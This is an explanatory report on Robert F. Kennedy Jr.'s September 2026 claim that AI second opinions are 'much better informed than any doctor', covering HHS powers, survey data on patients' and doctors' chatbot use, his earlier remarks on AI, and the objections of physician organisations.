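# Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s praise of AI second opinions for patients, September and October 2026

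## Who is Kennedy, what does his department control, and what is an AI second opinion?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is the United States secretary of health and human services, the cabinet member who runs the federal health department. On September 29, 2026, he told a summit in Washington that artificial intelligence (AI) can offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Littrell (2026) reported the remark and the objections of doctors' organisations in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. Judging the claim requires knowing what power Kennedy holds over medical AI and what a patient gets from consulting a chatbot.

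### Kennedy and the MAHA movement

Kennedy, who is 72, is a son of the senator Robert F. Kennedy and a nephew of President John F. Kennedy. He trained as a lawyer, not a doctor. He first became known for his work in environmental law and later became one of the country's best-known opponents of vaccines. From 2015 to 2023 he chaired Children's Health Defense, a nonprofit that campaigns against vaccination. He ran for president in the 2024 election, first as a Democrat and then as an independent, but suspended his campaign that August and backed Donald Trump. He took over the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on February 13, 2025, and still held the post at the end of November 2026.

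"Make America Healthy Again," or MAHA, was a slogan of Kennedy's campaign and is now the name of the movement he leads. According to Perrone (2026), in the Associated Press report *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, its followers worry about the influence of corporations on their health, particularly the makers of vaccines, drugs, processed foods and pesticides. Some are grassroots activists, the "MAHA moms." Others work in organisations that Kennedy's associates run outside government: MAHA Center Inc., which put on the September summit, a think tank called the MAHA Institute, and a political fundraising committee, MAHA PAC.

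The movement also has a presence inside the government. In a speech on September 17, 2026, Kennedy said the MAHA strategy was driving "more than 120 initiatives" across federal agencies, most of them from his own department. The quotation comes from Defend Public Health's *RFK Jr.'s Secretive Autism Crusade Endangers People With Autism* (2026), which is hostile to Kennedy.

### What the department controls

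HHS is a very large department, and most of it has little to do with chatbots. Four of its parts matter here.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical software counts as a regulated device, based on what the maker intends the product for. Software sold to diagnose or treat disease is in principle a device, and unless the risk is low, the company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. A company that offers a chatbot as a source of general health information, and tells users that it does not diagnose, is in a different legal position, even if the underlying model is the same. In 2016 Congress also removed from the device category some clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient information or advice bearing on a medical decision. That exemption covers tools for health professionals who can check the reasoning for themselves, but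 not tools for patients.

Most of the FDA's experience with AI so far is with software that helps doctors read images. Thomas Keane, a radiologist who heads the department's health IT office, told a Senate committee that more than three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA has authorised support radiology (*Statement of Thomas Keane, M.D*, 2026). The FDA lacks a permanent chief. Kennedy named an ally, Sara Brenner, as acting commissioner on November 30, two weeks after Trump withdrew his nominee for commissioner (PBS News, *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026).

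The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), led by Mehmet Oz, decides what the large public insurance programmes pay for. Medicare covers people over 65 and some disabled people. Medicaid, which CMS runs jointly with the states, covers people on low incomes. CMS does not license AI tools, but a clinic has much more reason to adopt one if Medicare pays for the service the tool supports, and private insurers often follow Medicare's coverage decisions.

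The health IT office, formally the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, deals with medical records. It certifies the record-keeping software that nearly every hospital and clinic in the country relies on, and it oversees a national network through which they exchange records. Together with the department's inspector general, it also enforces the law against "information blocking," which is what happens when a hospital or software company obstructs access to electronic health records. Keane told the senators that HHS had received more than 1,500 submissions through its complaint portal, most of them from patients. The office matters to AI second opinions for a simple reason: a patient can only show a chatbot the records that the patient can get hold of. (It had a longer name, with an assistant secretary's title attached, until HHS (2026) reversed a 2024 reorganisation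 on March 31.)

Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) in 2022, modeled on the Pentagon's research agency, to fund research too risky or ambitious for ordinary grants. It can pay a team to build a medical AI system, but it doesn't decide whether the system can be sold.

### What it takes to change a rule

Kennedy's speech at the summit did not change the FDA's definition of a device, Medicare's payment rates or the law on medical records. Keane's testimony names three "major levers" HHS has to speed up the use of AI in patient care: regulation, reimbursement, and research and development. Each works through documents and budgets, and some are much slower than others.

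Guidance is the quickest tool. In a guidance document, an agency explains how it interprets the law and which products it plans to leave alone. Guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does, and a later commissioner can rewrite it, but a company deciding whether to launch a health product will read it closely.

A regulation has the force of law, and an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them before issuing a final version. For example, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) is a rule the health IT office proposed on December 29, 2025, on certifying record software and on information blocking. Keane said it would remove more than half of the certification criteria and save developers $1.5 billion over ten years. When he testified in March, more than two months after publication, he still described these changes as proposed.

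Payment decisions can go through much the same procedure. Every year CMS issues a physician fee schedule, which sets what Medicare pays doctors for each service. The 2027 schedule became final in early November (HHS, *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule*, 2026). Anything beyond the powers Congress has given the department needs a new law, which the secretary can only ask Congress to pass.

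The department mostly does not control what counts as malpractice. A doctor commits malpractice when their failure to meet the standard of care injures a patient. That standard is what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the circumstances. State courts decide most malpractice cases, usually with other doctors as expert witnesses, so a health secretary cannot turn a practice into malpractice by calling it that.

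The speech could still have effects, because officials at the FDA and CMS work for Kennedy and can tell which proposals would please him. Patients don't need a new rule, since no federal law stops them from describing symptoms to a chatbot. Millions of people were doing so long before the summit.

### What a second opinion is, and how a chatbot produces one

In ordinary medicine, a second opinion is a judgment on a patient's diagnosis or treatment from a doctor who did not make the first one. Patients tend to seek one when a mistake would do serious harm, such as before major surgery, after a diagnosis of cancer or a rare disease, or when months of treatment have not worked. The second doctor reads the notes, looks again at the scans or tissue samples, and usually talks to and examines the patient.

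The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain disease one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. If the second doctor just goes along with the first one's notes, both will miss it one time in ten, and the patient has gained nothing. Real cases fall somewhere in between. Disagreement is also useful because it shows the patient that the diagnosis is uncertain, even though it doesn't show which doctor is right, and there may be time for another test before anyone operates.

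An AI second opinion is an AI system's view of a medical question, sought in addition to a doctor's. Patients usually get one from a health chatbot, which answers medical questions in conversation. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to compose answers piece by piece. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer health versions that can analyse a user's medical records. Perrone reports that the companies train their models on thousands of peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines and incorporate feedback from doctors.

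A patient starts by typing in symptoms, pasting in a lab result or uploading records. The software may then search the web or pick out the relevant pages of a long record, and pass that material to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on its training and those documents. The patient can ask follow-up questions, and the replies may include questions for the patient. The chatbot provides a summary rather than a search engine's list of websites to read, as the radiologist Ainsley MacLean told Berg (2024) in *What doctors want patients to know about using AI for health tips*.

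Nobody examines the patient during an AI second opinion, so nobody presses on the abdomen, listens to the chest or notices that the patient is grey and sweating. A photograph of a rash or a week of smartwatch readings supplies some of the missing information, but otherwise the chatbot has only what the patient thought to mention and what earlier doctors wrote down. The wording of the question can also matter. In 2024, MacLean had seen answers shift slightly within fifteen minutes because one word of the question was different. That doesn't show how accurate the models of 2026 are, but they too can only work with the description they get.

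An AI second opinion, like a second doctor's, may not be independent of the first. If a patient uploads the first doctor's notes, including the diagnosis, that diagnosis can influence the chatbot's answer. Uploading only the symptoms and test results makes the answer more independent but bases it on less information. A second doctor also holds a licence and owes the patient a duty of care, while a chatbot company's responsibility to its users for mistakes is far less settled.

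### How many patients and doctors already use AI

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in late June and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

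Only some of this use involves seeking a second opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new pain before seeing a doctor about it is getting a first opinion. The 22% who ask about a doctor's diagnosis come closest to what Kennedy praised, but this group includes people who only want a term explained.

Other surveys give different numbers, largely because their questions differ. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults use AI for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. In an earlier KFF poll, 32% had done so in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). West Health (2026), working with Gallup, put the share of users at one in four in a late 2025 survey, and more than half of those users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. When YouGov asked Americans where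 they turn first for health information, only 8% named AI tools, compared with 22% for health professionals and 24% for search engines.

Chatbot use for health is higher among wealthier adults, who generally have better access to doctors. In Pew's survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The age gap was wider, with 44% of adults under 30 using them but only 17% of those 65 and over, who are the most likely to have a long medical record and a serious decision to make. In KFF's March poll, however, 19% of those who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Sharing records is less common than asking questions. KFF found that 13% of all adults had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool.

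Doctors also use AI, at a higher rate than their patients. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (AMA, 2026) reports that 81% use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Most news reports cite the 81% figure.

In the full results, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% covers "any awareness or use." Of the 1,342 doctors who answered the question, 72% picked at least one use of AI from a list of 17, and another 9% were unsure which tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare 72% with 38%, a little less than double, though the list of uses has also grown since then. The trend is still upward, but much of the use is paperwork or reading. The most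 common use is summaries of research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, at 30%. Only 17% use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Patients often don't know whether their doctor uses AI. In results from Pew Research Center (2026), 16% of adults said a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said none had, and 46% were not sure. Doctors can also be unsure whether their patients use it. Of the doctors surveyed by the AMA, 30% thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

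The AMA also asked doctors how they felt about patients using AI for second opinions on a diagnosis or treatment plan. Forty percent said they would never or rarely want patients to do this, 37% said they would sometimes or definitely want it, and the rest had no strong feelings.

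## What did Kennedy say, and where did he say it?

Kennedy made the remarks on Tuesday, September 29, 2026, in an on-stage conversation with Vice President JD Vance at the Waldorf Astoria hotel in Washington. The organiser's programme, MAHA Center's *Agenda & Speakers* (2026), listed the conversation for 5:00 to 5:30 pm, the last slot of the day, with times subject to change.

October 2, which often appears beside the quotation, is the date of news coverage. Landi (2026), writing in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare that Friday, reported that Kennedy had spoken "on Tuesday." Gounder (2026) had already quoted him for CBS News on September 30, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Perrone discussed the same event on October 6, as did Defend Public Health's opinion piece *Whopper of the Week* (2026) on October 15. None of this coverage indicates that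 Kennedy repeated the claim on another occasion that week.

Kennedy and Vance had also appeared together at the first MAHA Summit, in the same hotel, on November 12, 2025. A search for the pair can easily turn up the Associated Press's *At 'Make America Healthy Again' summit, Vance praises RFK Jr* (2025), which is about that earlier event.

### The summit

National Memo's *MAHA Coup* (2026) quotes the organisers' description of the 2026 summit as a gathering of "senior health leaders across technology, business, and government." Perrone calls the audience invite-only, but the programme linked to a live stream, and Defend Public Health links to a recording on YouTube.

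Kennedy was speaking at a private event held by MAHA Center, a nonprofit. The programme carried a notice that the center does not coordinate with any government entity on planning or sponsorship, but many officials still took part. The comedian Russell Brand interviewed Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS. Kyle Diamantas, then the FDA's acting commissioner, sat on a panel about regulation. Several of Kennedy's own staff moderated or spoke in sessions.

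According to MAHA Center, the sessions before Kennedy's at five o'clock included two panels on AI. Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, was on a lunchtime panel called "AI and Healthcare," and Felipe Millon, who runs OpenAI's sales to government, was on a mid-afternoon panel called "Building the AI Health Stack." Both companies also sponsored the event, and Kennedy went on to recommend their products.

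### What he said to Vance

The conversation most likely moved from the medical record to Altman, then phones, tyranny and experts. This order fits both Defend Public Health's account and Gounder's, though writers often rearrange a speaker's points.

Kennedy began his argument by saying that a patient's medical record may be a thousand pages long and "You have six minutes with a doctor today." He said the doctor can't review the record in that time, "but AI can." Defend Public Health marks a cut here, then quotes the sentence that made the news, in which Kennedy said AI gives a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country."

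The accounts agree closely on that sentence. AI "gives" the opinion in one, "offers" it in Littrell and "provides" it in Landi, but those verbs are mostly the reporters' own. The words from "much better informed" onwards are the same in every account. The headlines were less exact. Landymore (2026), in *RFK Jr Announcing That AI Is Now Better Than Human Doctors*, shortened "better informed" to "better." That is a bigger claim, since a medical student who has just read a patient's whole file is better informed about the patient than the surgeon is, but is still less qualified to operate.

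Kennedy then told Vance about a recent meeting with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Kennedy, Altman was impressed by how good AI medical advice had become and called it "malpractice" for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe "without at least checking AI."

The accounts differ on the verb. In Landymore's version, Altman said it *would be* malpractice. Littrell has *would now be*, and Defend Public Health has *should be*. All three put the verb outside the quotation marks, so they don't establish which one Kennedy used. The difference matters because "would now be" describes the law as it stands, while "should be" proposes a change to it, and a doctor could sympathise with the proposal and still be certain that the description is false.

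The story is also second-hand, since all three accounts rely on Kennedy's retelling of a private conversation for Altman's words. It is easy to confuse with a remark that Millon made at the summit earlier that day, which Littrell quotes: "It is medical malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI today." Millon's sentence has no "would" or "should", and it is less clear about who has to do what. In Kennedy's telling, Altman was talking about doctors who diagnose and prescribe, whereas patients are usually the ones who get second opinions.

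Kennedy also said that HHS wants Americans to have their full medical records on their phones and to use AI to synthesise them, according to Defend Public Health. The same passage alarmed Kyrylenko (2026), whose article *MAHA Goes Digital*, in the right-wing magazine *The New American*, described Kennedy as advocating AI to "store, link, and access Americans' health data." In Defend Public Health's description, patients hold their records and decide what to do with them, whereas Kyrylenko describes one linked system in which it isn't obvious who would access the data. A phone app that pulls records from several hospitals could fit both descriptions.

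Kennedy gave the project a political purpose, saying AI has the power "to free us from medical tyranny." According to Perrone, it would do this by letting people "fact check their own medical advice."

He then turned from doctors to government. He said Americans would never again "be dominated by public officials who tell us, 'Trust the experts.'" He gave three examples, which Landymore takes from the *New York Times*. On masks, he said, "If somebody tells you, 'Masks work, trust the experts,' AI may tell you otherwise." On social distancing, he said AI "may correct" the experts. And if somebody tells you that a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, or that you need it to protect your grandmother, he said, "AI may say it actually doesn't do that."

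All three examples echo arguments from the COVID-19 pandemic. They concern advice that officials give to everyone rather than one patient's diagnosis, so none is a second opinion in the usual sense. Kennedy said "may" each time, so he did not predict that a chatbot would agree with him.

The White House happened to launch its own chatbot, America.gov, on the same day that Kennedy told Americans AI would free them from officials. It is billed as giving "simple answers only from official government sources." Gounder put 37 health questions to it and found that its answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs.

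The lines that spread from Kennedy's conversation with Vance were all Kennedy's, and they don't show whether Vance agreed about malpractice, questioned the attack on experts or just moved on. Defend Public Health describes the two men discussing the uses of AI in health care, with Kennedy explaining to Vance what the department wants. Vance was a friendly interviewer, and at the first summit he had praised Kennedy "for defying convention," in the words of the Associated Press headline. But appearing on stage with Kennedy doesn't mean the vice president endorsed everything he said, and it would be wrong to quote Vance in support of any of these claims on that basis.

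The remarks also come from fewer original reports than the number of outlets carrying them suggests. Landymore credits the *Times* for "medical tyranny" and for the passage on experts. Defend Public Health links to Landymore for "medical tyranny" and to the *Times* for the Altman story. The wording is still fairly secure, because Perrone's report for the Associated Press matches it on tyranny and on experts, and a recording exists.

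### Four claims in one conversation

Kennedy made four arguments without separating them, and people who agreed or disagreed with "what RFK said about AI" were often reacting to different ones. Each argument needs different evidence.

1. **AI can read what a doctor has no time to read.** This is about capacity, and Kennedy's numbers make the problem vivid. At a minute a page, a thousand-page record would take almost seventeen hours to read. A visit ten times as long as his six minutes would cover sixty pages. Doctors cope by looking for the parts that seem relevant, and the worry is that they miss something on page 740. For AI to help, the patient has to be able to get the record, the software has to take in all of it, and it has to notice page 740 as well.

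2. **AI is better informed than any doctor.** "Informed" could mean informed about the patient or informed about medicine. Coming straight after the thousand pages, the sentence sounds like the former: software that has read the file knows more about you than a doctor who hasn't. But "any doctor in the country" suggests the latter, because it takes in the leading specialist in your disease, with your whole file and a free afternoon. Beating a rushed doctor on knowledge of the file is much easier than beating that specialist. On either reading, being well informed is only part of giving good advice.

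3. **It is malpractice for a doctor not to consult AI.** Kennedy attributed this one to Altman, and he told the story approvingly. It is a claim about law or about what the law should become, depending on the missing verb. The duty in it is small. A doctor who checks AI, disagrees with it and carries on as before has done all that "at least checking" requires.

4. **AI frees patients from dependence on experts.** This is a political claim, and it has two targets. "Medical advice" comes mostly from a patient's own doctor, while the people who say "trust the experts" are, in Kennedy's telling, public officials. It also depends on what patients do with the answer. Someone who follows the chatbot's reasoning back to the evidence has gained some independence. Someone who can't do that, and takes its word because it is better informed than any doctor, has found a new expert to depend on.

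A person can accept the first claim and reject the rest. Reading quickly makes an assistant useful, but it doesn't make it a better judge than the doctor. The malpractice claim doesn't depend on AI being better informed. Pharmacists use software to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations because it catches mistakes, without assuming it contains more medical knowledge than they have. Doctors could have a duty to consult AI for the same reason.

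A department would also carry out the third and fourth claims quite differently. If doctors must consult AI before they prescribe, the patient still goes to the doctor and gets a better-checked prescription. Patients who use AI to fact-check the doctor do so outside the consulting room, and have to decide which to believe when the two disagree. Kennedy seems to have wanted both, and the two are compatible.

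### How his department explained it

A week later, HHS made the case more gently. Perrone had asked medical experts about the speech, and one, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, objected that AI draws on the medical literature and so delivers the same expertise Kennedy wanted to escape. Emily Hilliard, an HHS spokesperson, replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology. She said Kennedy wants Americans to have more control of their health data, with AI helping them understand it, question it, compare it with the evidence and "make better decisions with their doctors." She added that AI would speed up doctors' work and leave them "more time to treat and care for patients."

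Some of this was in the speech. Kennedy's passage about phones also expressed the wish to give patients their own data, and "compare it with the evidence" is a milder way of saying "fact check." But Kennedy described patients checking the *advice* they receive, which means checking the doctor, whereas Hilliard describes them questioning their *data* and then deciding together with the doctor.

Kennedy cited the six-minute visit as a reason for patients to get an opinion from AI, which has time to read. Hilliard sees the doctor's shortage of time as a problem that AI can ease, leaving the doctor more time for the patient. If it does, the visit improves and patients have less reason to bypass the doctor.

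Hilliard's explanation keeps the first of the four claims and softens the fourth enough that most doctors could accept it. Perrone quotes nothing from Hilliard on the claims about malpractice and about AI being better informed than any doctor in the country. The explanation also doesn't fully answer Emanuel, because a patient who asks a chatbot to compare a test result with the evidence is mostly asking what is in the medical literature about it.

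## Had Kennedy said this before?

Kennedy had said parts of it. He compared AI with "any doctor" in January 2025, about two weeks before he took office, and that summer he told Americans to stop trusting experts. Before September 2026 he mostly kept the two ideas separate, and his best-documented remarks on AI were about what it could do for his department.

### An AI nurse for Wyoming

At Kennedy's confirmation hearing before the Senate Finance Committee on January 29, 2025, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming asked him about the shortage of money and staff in rural health care. Kennedy answered that rural hospitals were closing fast and that Donald Trump had asked him to stop the closures with AI and telemedicine. He gave the example of an AI nurse "that you cannot distinguish from a human being," which he credited to the Cleveland Clinic. *RFK Jr. says AI nurse that diagnoses 'as good as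 any doctor'* (Finnegan, 2025) quotes him as adding that it "has diagnosed as good as any doctor." MobiHealthNews' *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. touts AI to address problems facing rural hospitals* has "diagnostics" instead of "diagnosed," which makes the
 claim about the nurse's ability rather than cases it had already handled.

A Cleveland Clinic spokeswoman wrote, "We have not developed an AI nurse as part of our efforts," in a statement published in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic rejects RFK Jr.'s statement on AI nurse*. Kennedy had told the senators that he saw the innovation at the clinic "the other day," so he may have watched another company's product there. MedCity News guessed in *RFK Jr* that it was a phone agent from Hippocratic AI, which builds software to talk with patients. But Hippocratic's chief executive, Munjal Shah, had said in 2023 that the company would not let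 anyone use its agent for diagnosis: "I don't think it's safe, honestly." If the guess is right, Kennedy heard a convincing conversation and concluded that the software could diagnose.

Kennedy's case to Barrasso was about access. In a town without a doctor, software is worth having if it is better than nothing. But from the start, he also said that the nurse matched *any* doctor, and that the technology could bring "concierge care to every American," with Wyoming, Montana and Alaska as the hard cases. (Concierge patients pay a fee, usually yearly, for easy access to their doctor.)

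### AI for the department

Kennedy didn't mention the AI nurse in his next round of testimony, on May 14, 2025, when he defended the department's budget before a House committee in the morning and a Senate committee later that day. "The AI revolution has arrived," he told the House, according to the transcript in Rev's *House Hearing on HHS 2026 Budget Request*, and he said HHS was already using the technology to manage health data "more efficiently and securely." This was the sixth item on his list of priorities, under cybersecurity and health IT. A few minutes earlier he had said that 83 million Americans lack adequate access to primary care doctors, but he didn't connect AI to that problem as he had in January.

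*The President's Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), Kennedy's written statement to the Senate committee, doesn't mention AI. At the hearing, however, he told senators that HHS was "very, very aggressively implementing AI," according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He said the department had hired talented people from Silicon Valley and could shorten clinical trials. The White House was asking Congress to cut the department's discretionary budget by about a quarter, and some 20,000 employees had already left or were leaving. Kennedy presented AI as a way for a smaller department to keep up.

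In an interview with the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson, published on June 30, 2025, Kennedy said people should stop trusting experts, but he was complaining that officials had discouraged Americans from doing their own research on COVID-19. Two headlines from the time pair that advice with AI, which can make the interview look like an earlier version of the September 2026 speech. General's *RFK Jr. urges Americans to 'stop trusting experts' as he touts AI* reports that he told Carlson "trusting the experts is not a feature of science" and called it a feature of religion and totalitarianism. Latin Times' *RFK Jr Declares 'Stop Trusting Experts' as He Pledges AI Revamp* quotes him as saying, "We need to stop trusting the experts, right?"

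Discoveries in Health Policy's blog post *RFK Jr on Tucker Carlson* (2025) reproduces, from a transcript, Kennedy's remarks on AI in the same interview. He said the FDA would use AI to approve drugs quickly without animal tests and that CMS would use it to catch fraud. Officials would also use it to search data on the whole population to see, for example, which of several diabetes drugs works best and which has the most side effects. That could change what a doctor prescribes, but officials would be the ones consulting the AI. The passage doesn't mention trust in experts or patients asking a chatbot for a second opinion, and it was mostly headline writers who connected his remarks on AI with those on experts.

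Vaccines are the exception, because Kennedy did want AI to check what experts say about them, though his own department would run the check. He has long accused health officials of playing down the harms of vaccines, and he told Carlson that he would use AI to replace or supplement the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a federal database of suspected side effects, with "a system that actually works." The vaccine scientist Paul Offit, quoted by The Verge Today, did not believe Kennedy would oversee such a system fairly and expected him to make vaccines "less available, less affordable, and more feared."

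### A doctor in every pocket

Kennedy began talking about patients again in early 2026, after HHS had published the AI strategy described in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again* (Swenson, 2025). In Nashville that February, on the department's Take Back Your Health tour, he said that AI would transform medicine, eliminate fraud and put a virtual doctor in everyone's pocket. The virtual doctor claim is a reporter's paraphrase, so his own words may have been more modest.

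He addressed state lawmakers at the Tennessee Capitol on February 4. The Nashville Scene's account doesn't mention AI, but it shows that he was still thinking about rural medicine. He promoted a $50 billion federal programme for rural health and said that when a hospital closes, "the communities collapse around them." A virtual doctor would suit those places, though by now he was also promising one to people who live near a hospital.

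Kennedy had also talked about medical records on phones early that year. In the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. touts MAHA's plans for Year 2*, he imagines someone from New Jersey who gets hit by a car in Portland, Oregon. The patient won't have to spend an hour filling in forms, he says, because "the doctor will have your medical records on your cellphone." In his example, the doctor reads the records and treats the patient better as a result. In September he still described the records as being on the phone, but he wanted AI to read them because the doctor had no time to.

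Kennedy went further than in his earlier remarks in April 2026, when he told the Senate's health committee that AI "may at some point make FDA even irrelevant." He was talking about the FDA, an agency he oversees, in reply to a question from Senator Alan Armstrong about AI and the future of drug approval, which is reported in Fierce Healthcare's *RFK Jr. continues congressional hearing appearances to talk White House budget plan*. Kennedy had first said that the FDA was using AI in all its functions and had "dramatically" shortened approval times. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) dates the hearing to April 22, while the Fierce Healthcare article dates it to April 21.

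The longer clip in WNYC's *Why RFK Jr. is Projecting a More 'Moderate' MAHA Stance* includes his reasons. He expected AI to produce "personalized medicine for every citizen," and said he had just read about a man who used AI to develop a treatment that cured his dog's cancer. He didn't explain who would ensure such treatments were safe. In 2025 he had wanted AI to make the FDA faster, but now he could imagine doing without the agency. In the same answer he called AI "very dangerous potentially," a warning missing from the widely quoted lines of his September speech.

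In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a story much like the one Kennedy told in September. It was about Morgan Gleason, 27, whose mother, Amy, advises Kennedy on bringing AI into health care. Morgan had been ill with an autoimmune disorder for more than a decade. In the summer of 2025, she uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT, which gave a different diagnosis from her doctors'. The new assessment got her into a clinical trial. There is no evidence that Kennedy was thinking of Morgan when he spoke of thousand-page records.

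### What was new in September

Kennedy's quotations only half support the idea that he moved from access for rural patients to AI that beats every doctor. In January 2025 he said an AI nurse could diagnose "as good as any doctor." His later phrase, "much better informed than any doctor," sounds stronger, but diagnosis is harder than being well informed, so in that respect the earlier claim was bolder.

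The larger change is in the kind of patient Kennedy described. His rural Wyoming example involved a patient with no doctor nearby, for whom AI would fill the gap. In the September speech, the patient sees a doctor for six minutes and uses AI to check what the doctor says. Kennedy was still talking about scarcity, since a six-minute visit reflects a shortage of doctors' time, which can affect patients in Manhattan too. But when a patient has a doctor, AI's answer can contradict the doctor's, and that gave Kennedy a way to connect AI with his older complaint about experts. He had made that complaint to Carlson without suggesting chatbots as a remedy.

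The suggestion that doctors commit malpractice if they don't consult AI seems to have been new as well. In earlier testimony and interviews, Kennedy promised that AI would help doctors, stand in for them or speed up the agencies that regulate drugs. He didn't say doctors had a duty to use it.

Kennedy argued the same way each time. In January 2025 he relied on a demonstration he had seen, in April 2026 on an article about a dog, and in September on a conversation with Sam Altman, who sells the product. A story can show that something is possible, but not how often it works, and reporters discredited the one about the nurse as soon as they called the clinic.

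### Can he distrust experts and trust AI?

Critics see a contradiction here, since AI's medical knowledge comes from the authorities Kennedy distrusts. Ezekiel Emanuel raised this objection, and Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, made a milder version of it to Perrone. Wachter agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but he expected it mostly to reinforce what medical professionals recommend rather than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours. If Wachter is right, many people who ask a chatbot to check their doctor's advice on vaccines will get the same advice.

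Kennedy has also been inconsistent about companies. He has spent much of his time in office attacking the food industry over dyes and additives. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, told Perrone he was surprised that someone so suspicious of "big food" did not see "the risk that market incentives may diverge from the public good" in AI. For instance, a chatbot company might gain from keeping people talking when they should be going to a hospital. Kennedy's usual answer to corporate influence is disclosure, but it is much easier to list ingredients on a packet than to explain why a model gave one answer rather than another.

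Read charitably, Kennedy objects to taking anyone's word for it and thinks patients should be able to check any authority against the evidence. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics for an ordinary cold. The patient learns from a chatbot that colds are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't treat, and asks the doctor to explain the prescription. The check works because the software was trained on the medical literature. A patient can consistently distrust one doctor's judgment and trust the research that the doctor should have followed, and on this reading Emanuel is describing what makes the tool useful.

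Some of Kennedy's other remarks fit this reading well. In Nashville he said the government's job was to give Americans "good information" about food and let them choose. He applied the principle to himself in May 2025, when he told the House committee, "I don't think people should be taking medical advice from me," as ABC News (2025) reported. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Katie Miller* (2026) summarizes a podcast from early 2026 in which Kennedy urges parents to do their own research, says he wants every American to be "the CEO of their own health," and promises that AI will give the public almost instant access to government records. ChatGPT wrote that summary, so the wording may be off.

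But Kennedy often distrusts the evidence too. In his written statement of May 2025, he accused the National Institutes of Health, the part of his department that funds medical research, of spreading "misleading information." He told Carlson, falsely, that vaccines have "never been properly studied." If he believes that, he has little reason to expect a sound answer on vaccines from a chatbot trained on the studies. He could reply that AI should reanalyze the raw data, as he hoped it would with reports of vaccine injuries, but that would be a research project that a patient with a phone can't carry out.

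His September examples also all involved AI correcting officials he had opposed during the pandemic. Checking *any* authority would have to include checking Kennedy himself, as the current health secretary, but he gave no example of a chatbot telling a patient that one of his claims was wrong.

Having an AI system also does not guarantee that anyone does the checking. In 2025 a commission that Kennedy chaired published a report on children's health, and reviewers found that it cited studies that do not exist. General reports that many of those references apparently came from AI.

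## Who objected, who agreed, and why?

Doctors' organisations objected quickly, and within a week academics and some of Kennedy's allies had joined them. These critics disagreed about how good medical AI is, and a few accepted much of what Kennedy had said.

### The doctors' organisations

Six of the largest doctors' organisations in the United States answered Kennedy's claims in a joint statement that did not name anyone. The signatories were the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American College of Physicians (which represents specialists in internal medicine), the American College of Surgeons and the American Medical Association.

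Littrell dates the statement to September 30, the day after the summit. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated October 1, and the college wrote there that the six organizations had issued it "today." September 30 is probably right, because Littrell's article came out on October 1 and a reporter is unlikely to mistake that morning's news for the previous day's. The college may have posted its copy late.

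The groups objected to the claims that AI is inherently better informed than doctors and that patients can't trust a doctor to make a clinical decision without first consulting AI. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." Kennedy came close to the first claim on stage when he said "any doctor in the country," though he didn't use the word "inherently." The second resembles his story about Sam Altman and, even more closely, the remark by OpenAI's Felipe Millon that not getting an AI second opinion is malpractice. The groups named no one, which let them answer both Kennedy and OpenAI. They may also have wanted to avoid a personal quarrel with Kennedy, whose department sets Medicare's payment rates, though that is a guess.

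They argued that doctors do more than know things. Doctors "ask questions, understand each patient's unique needs and circumstances," they wrote, and then exercise judgment and take responsibility for the care they give. For example, two 80-year-old women might have the same high blood pressure, but one has fallen twice this winter and hasn't told anyone. A drug that lowers her blood pressure may make her dizzy, and another fall could break her hip. The two women's records look alike, so nobody will learn about the falls without asking.

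A well-trained chatbot can ask about falls too, but a doctor's responsibility is harder to copy. The doctor who prescribes the drug will probably see the woman again, and may have to answer to a licensing board or a court if things go badly.

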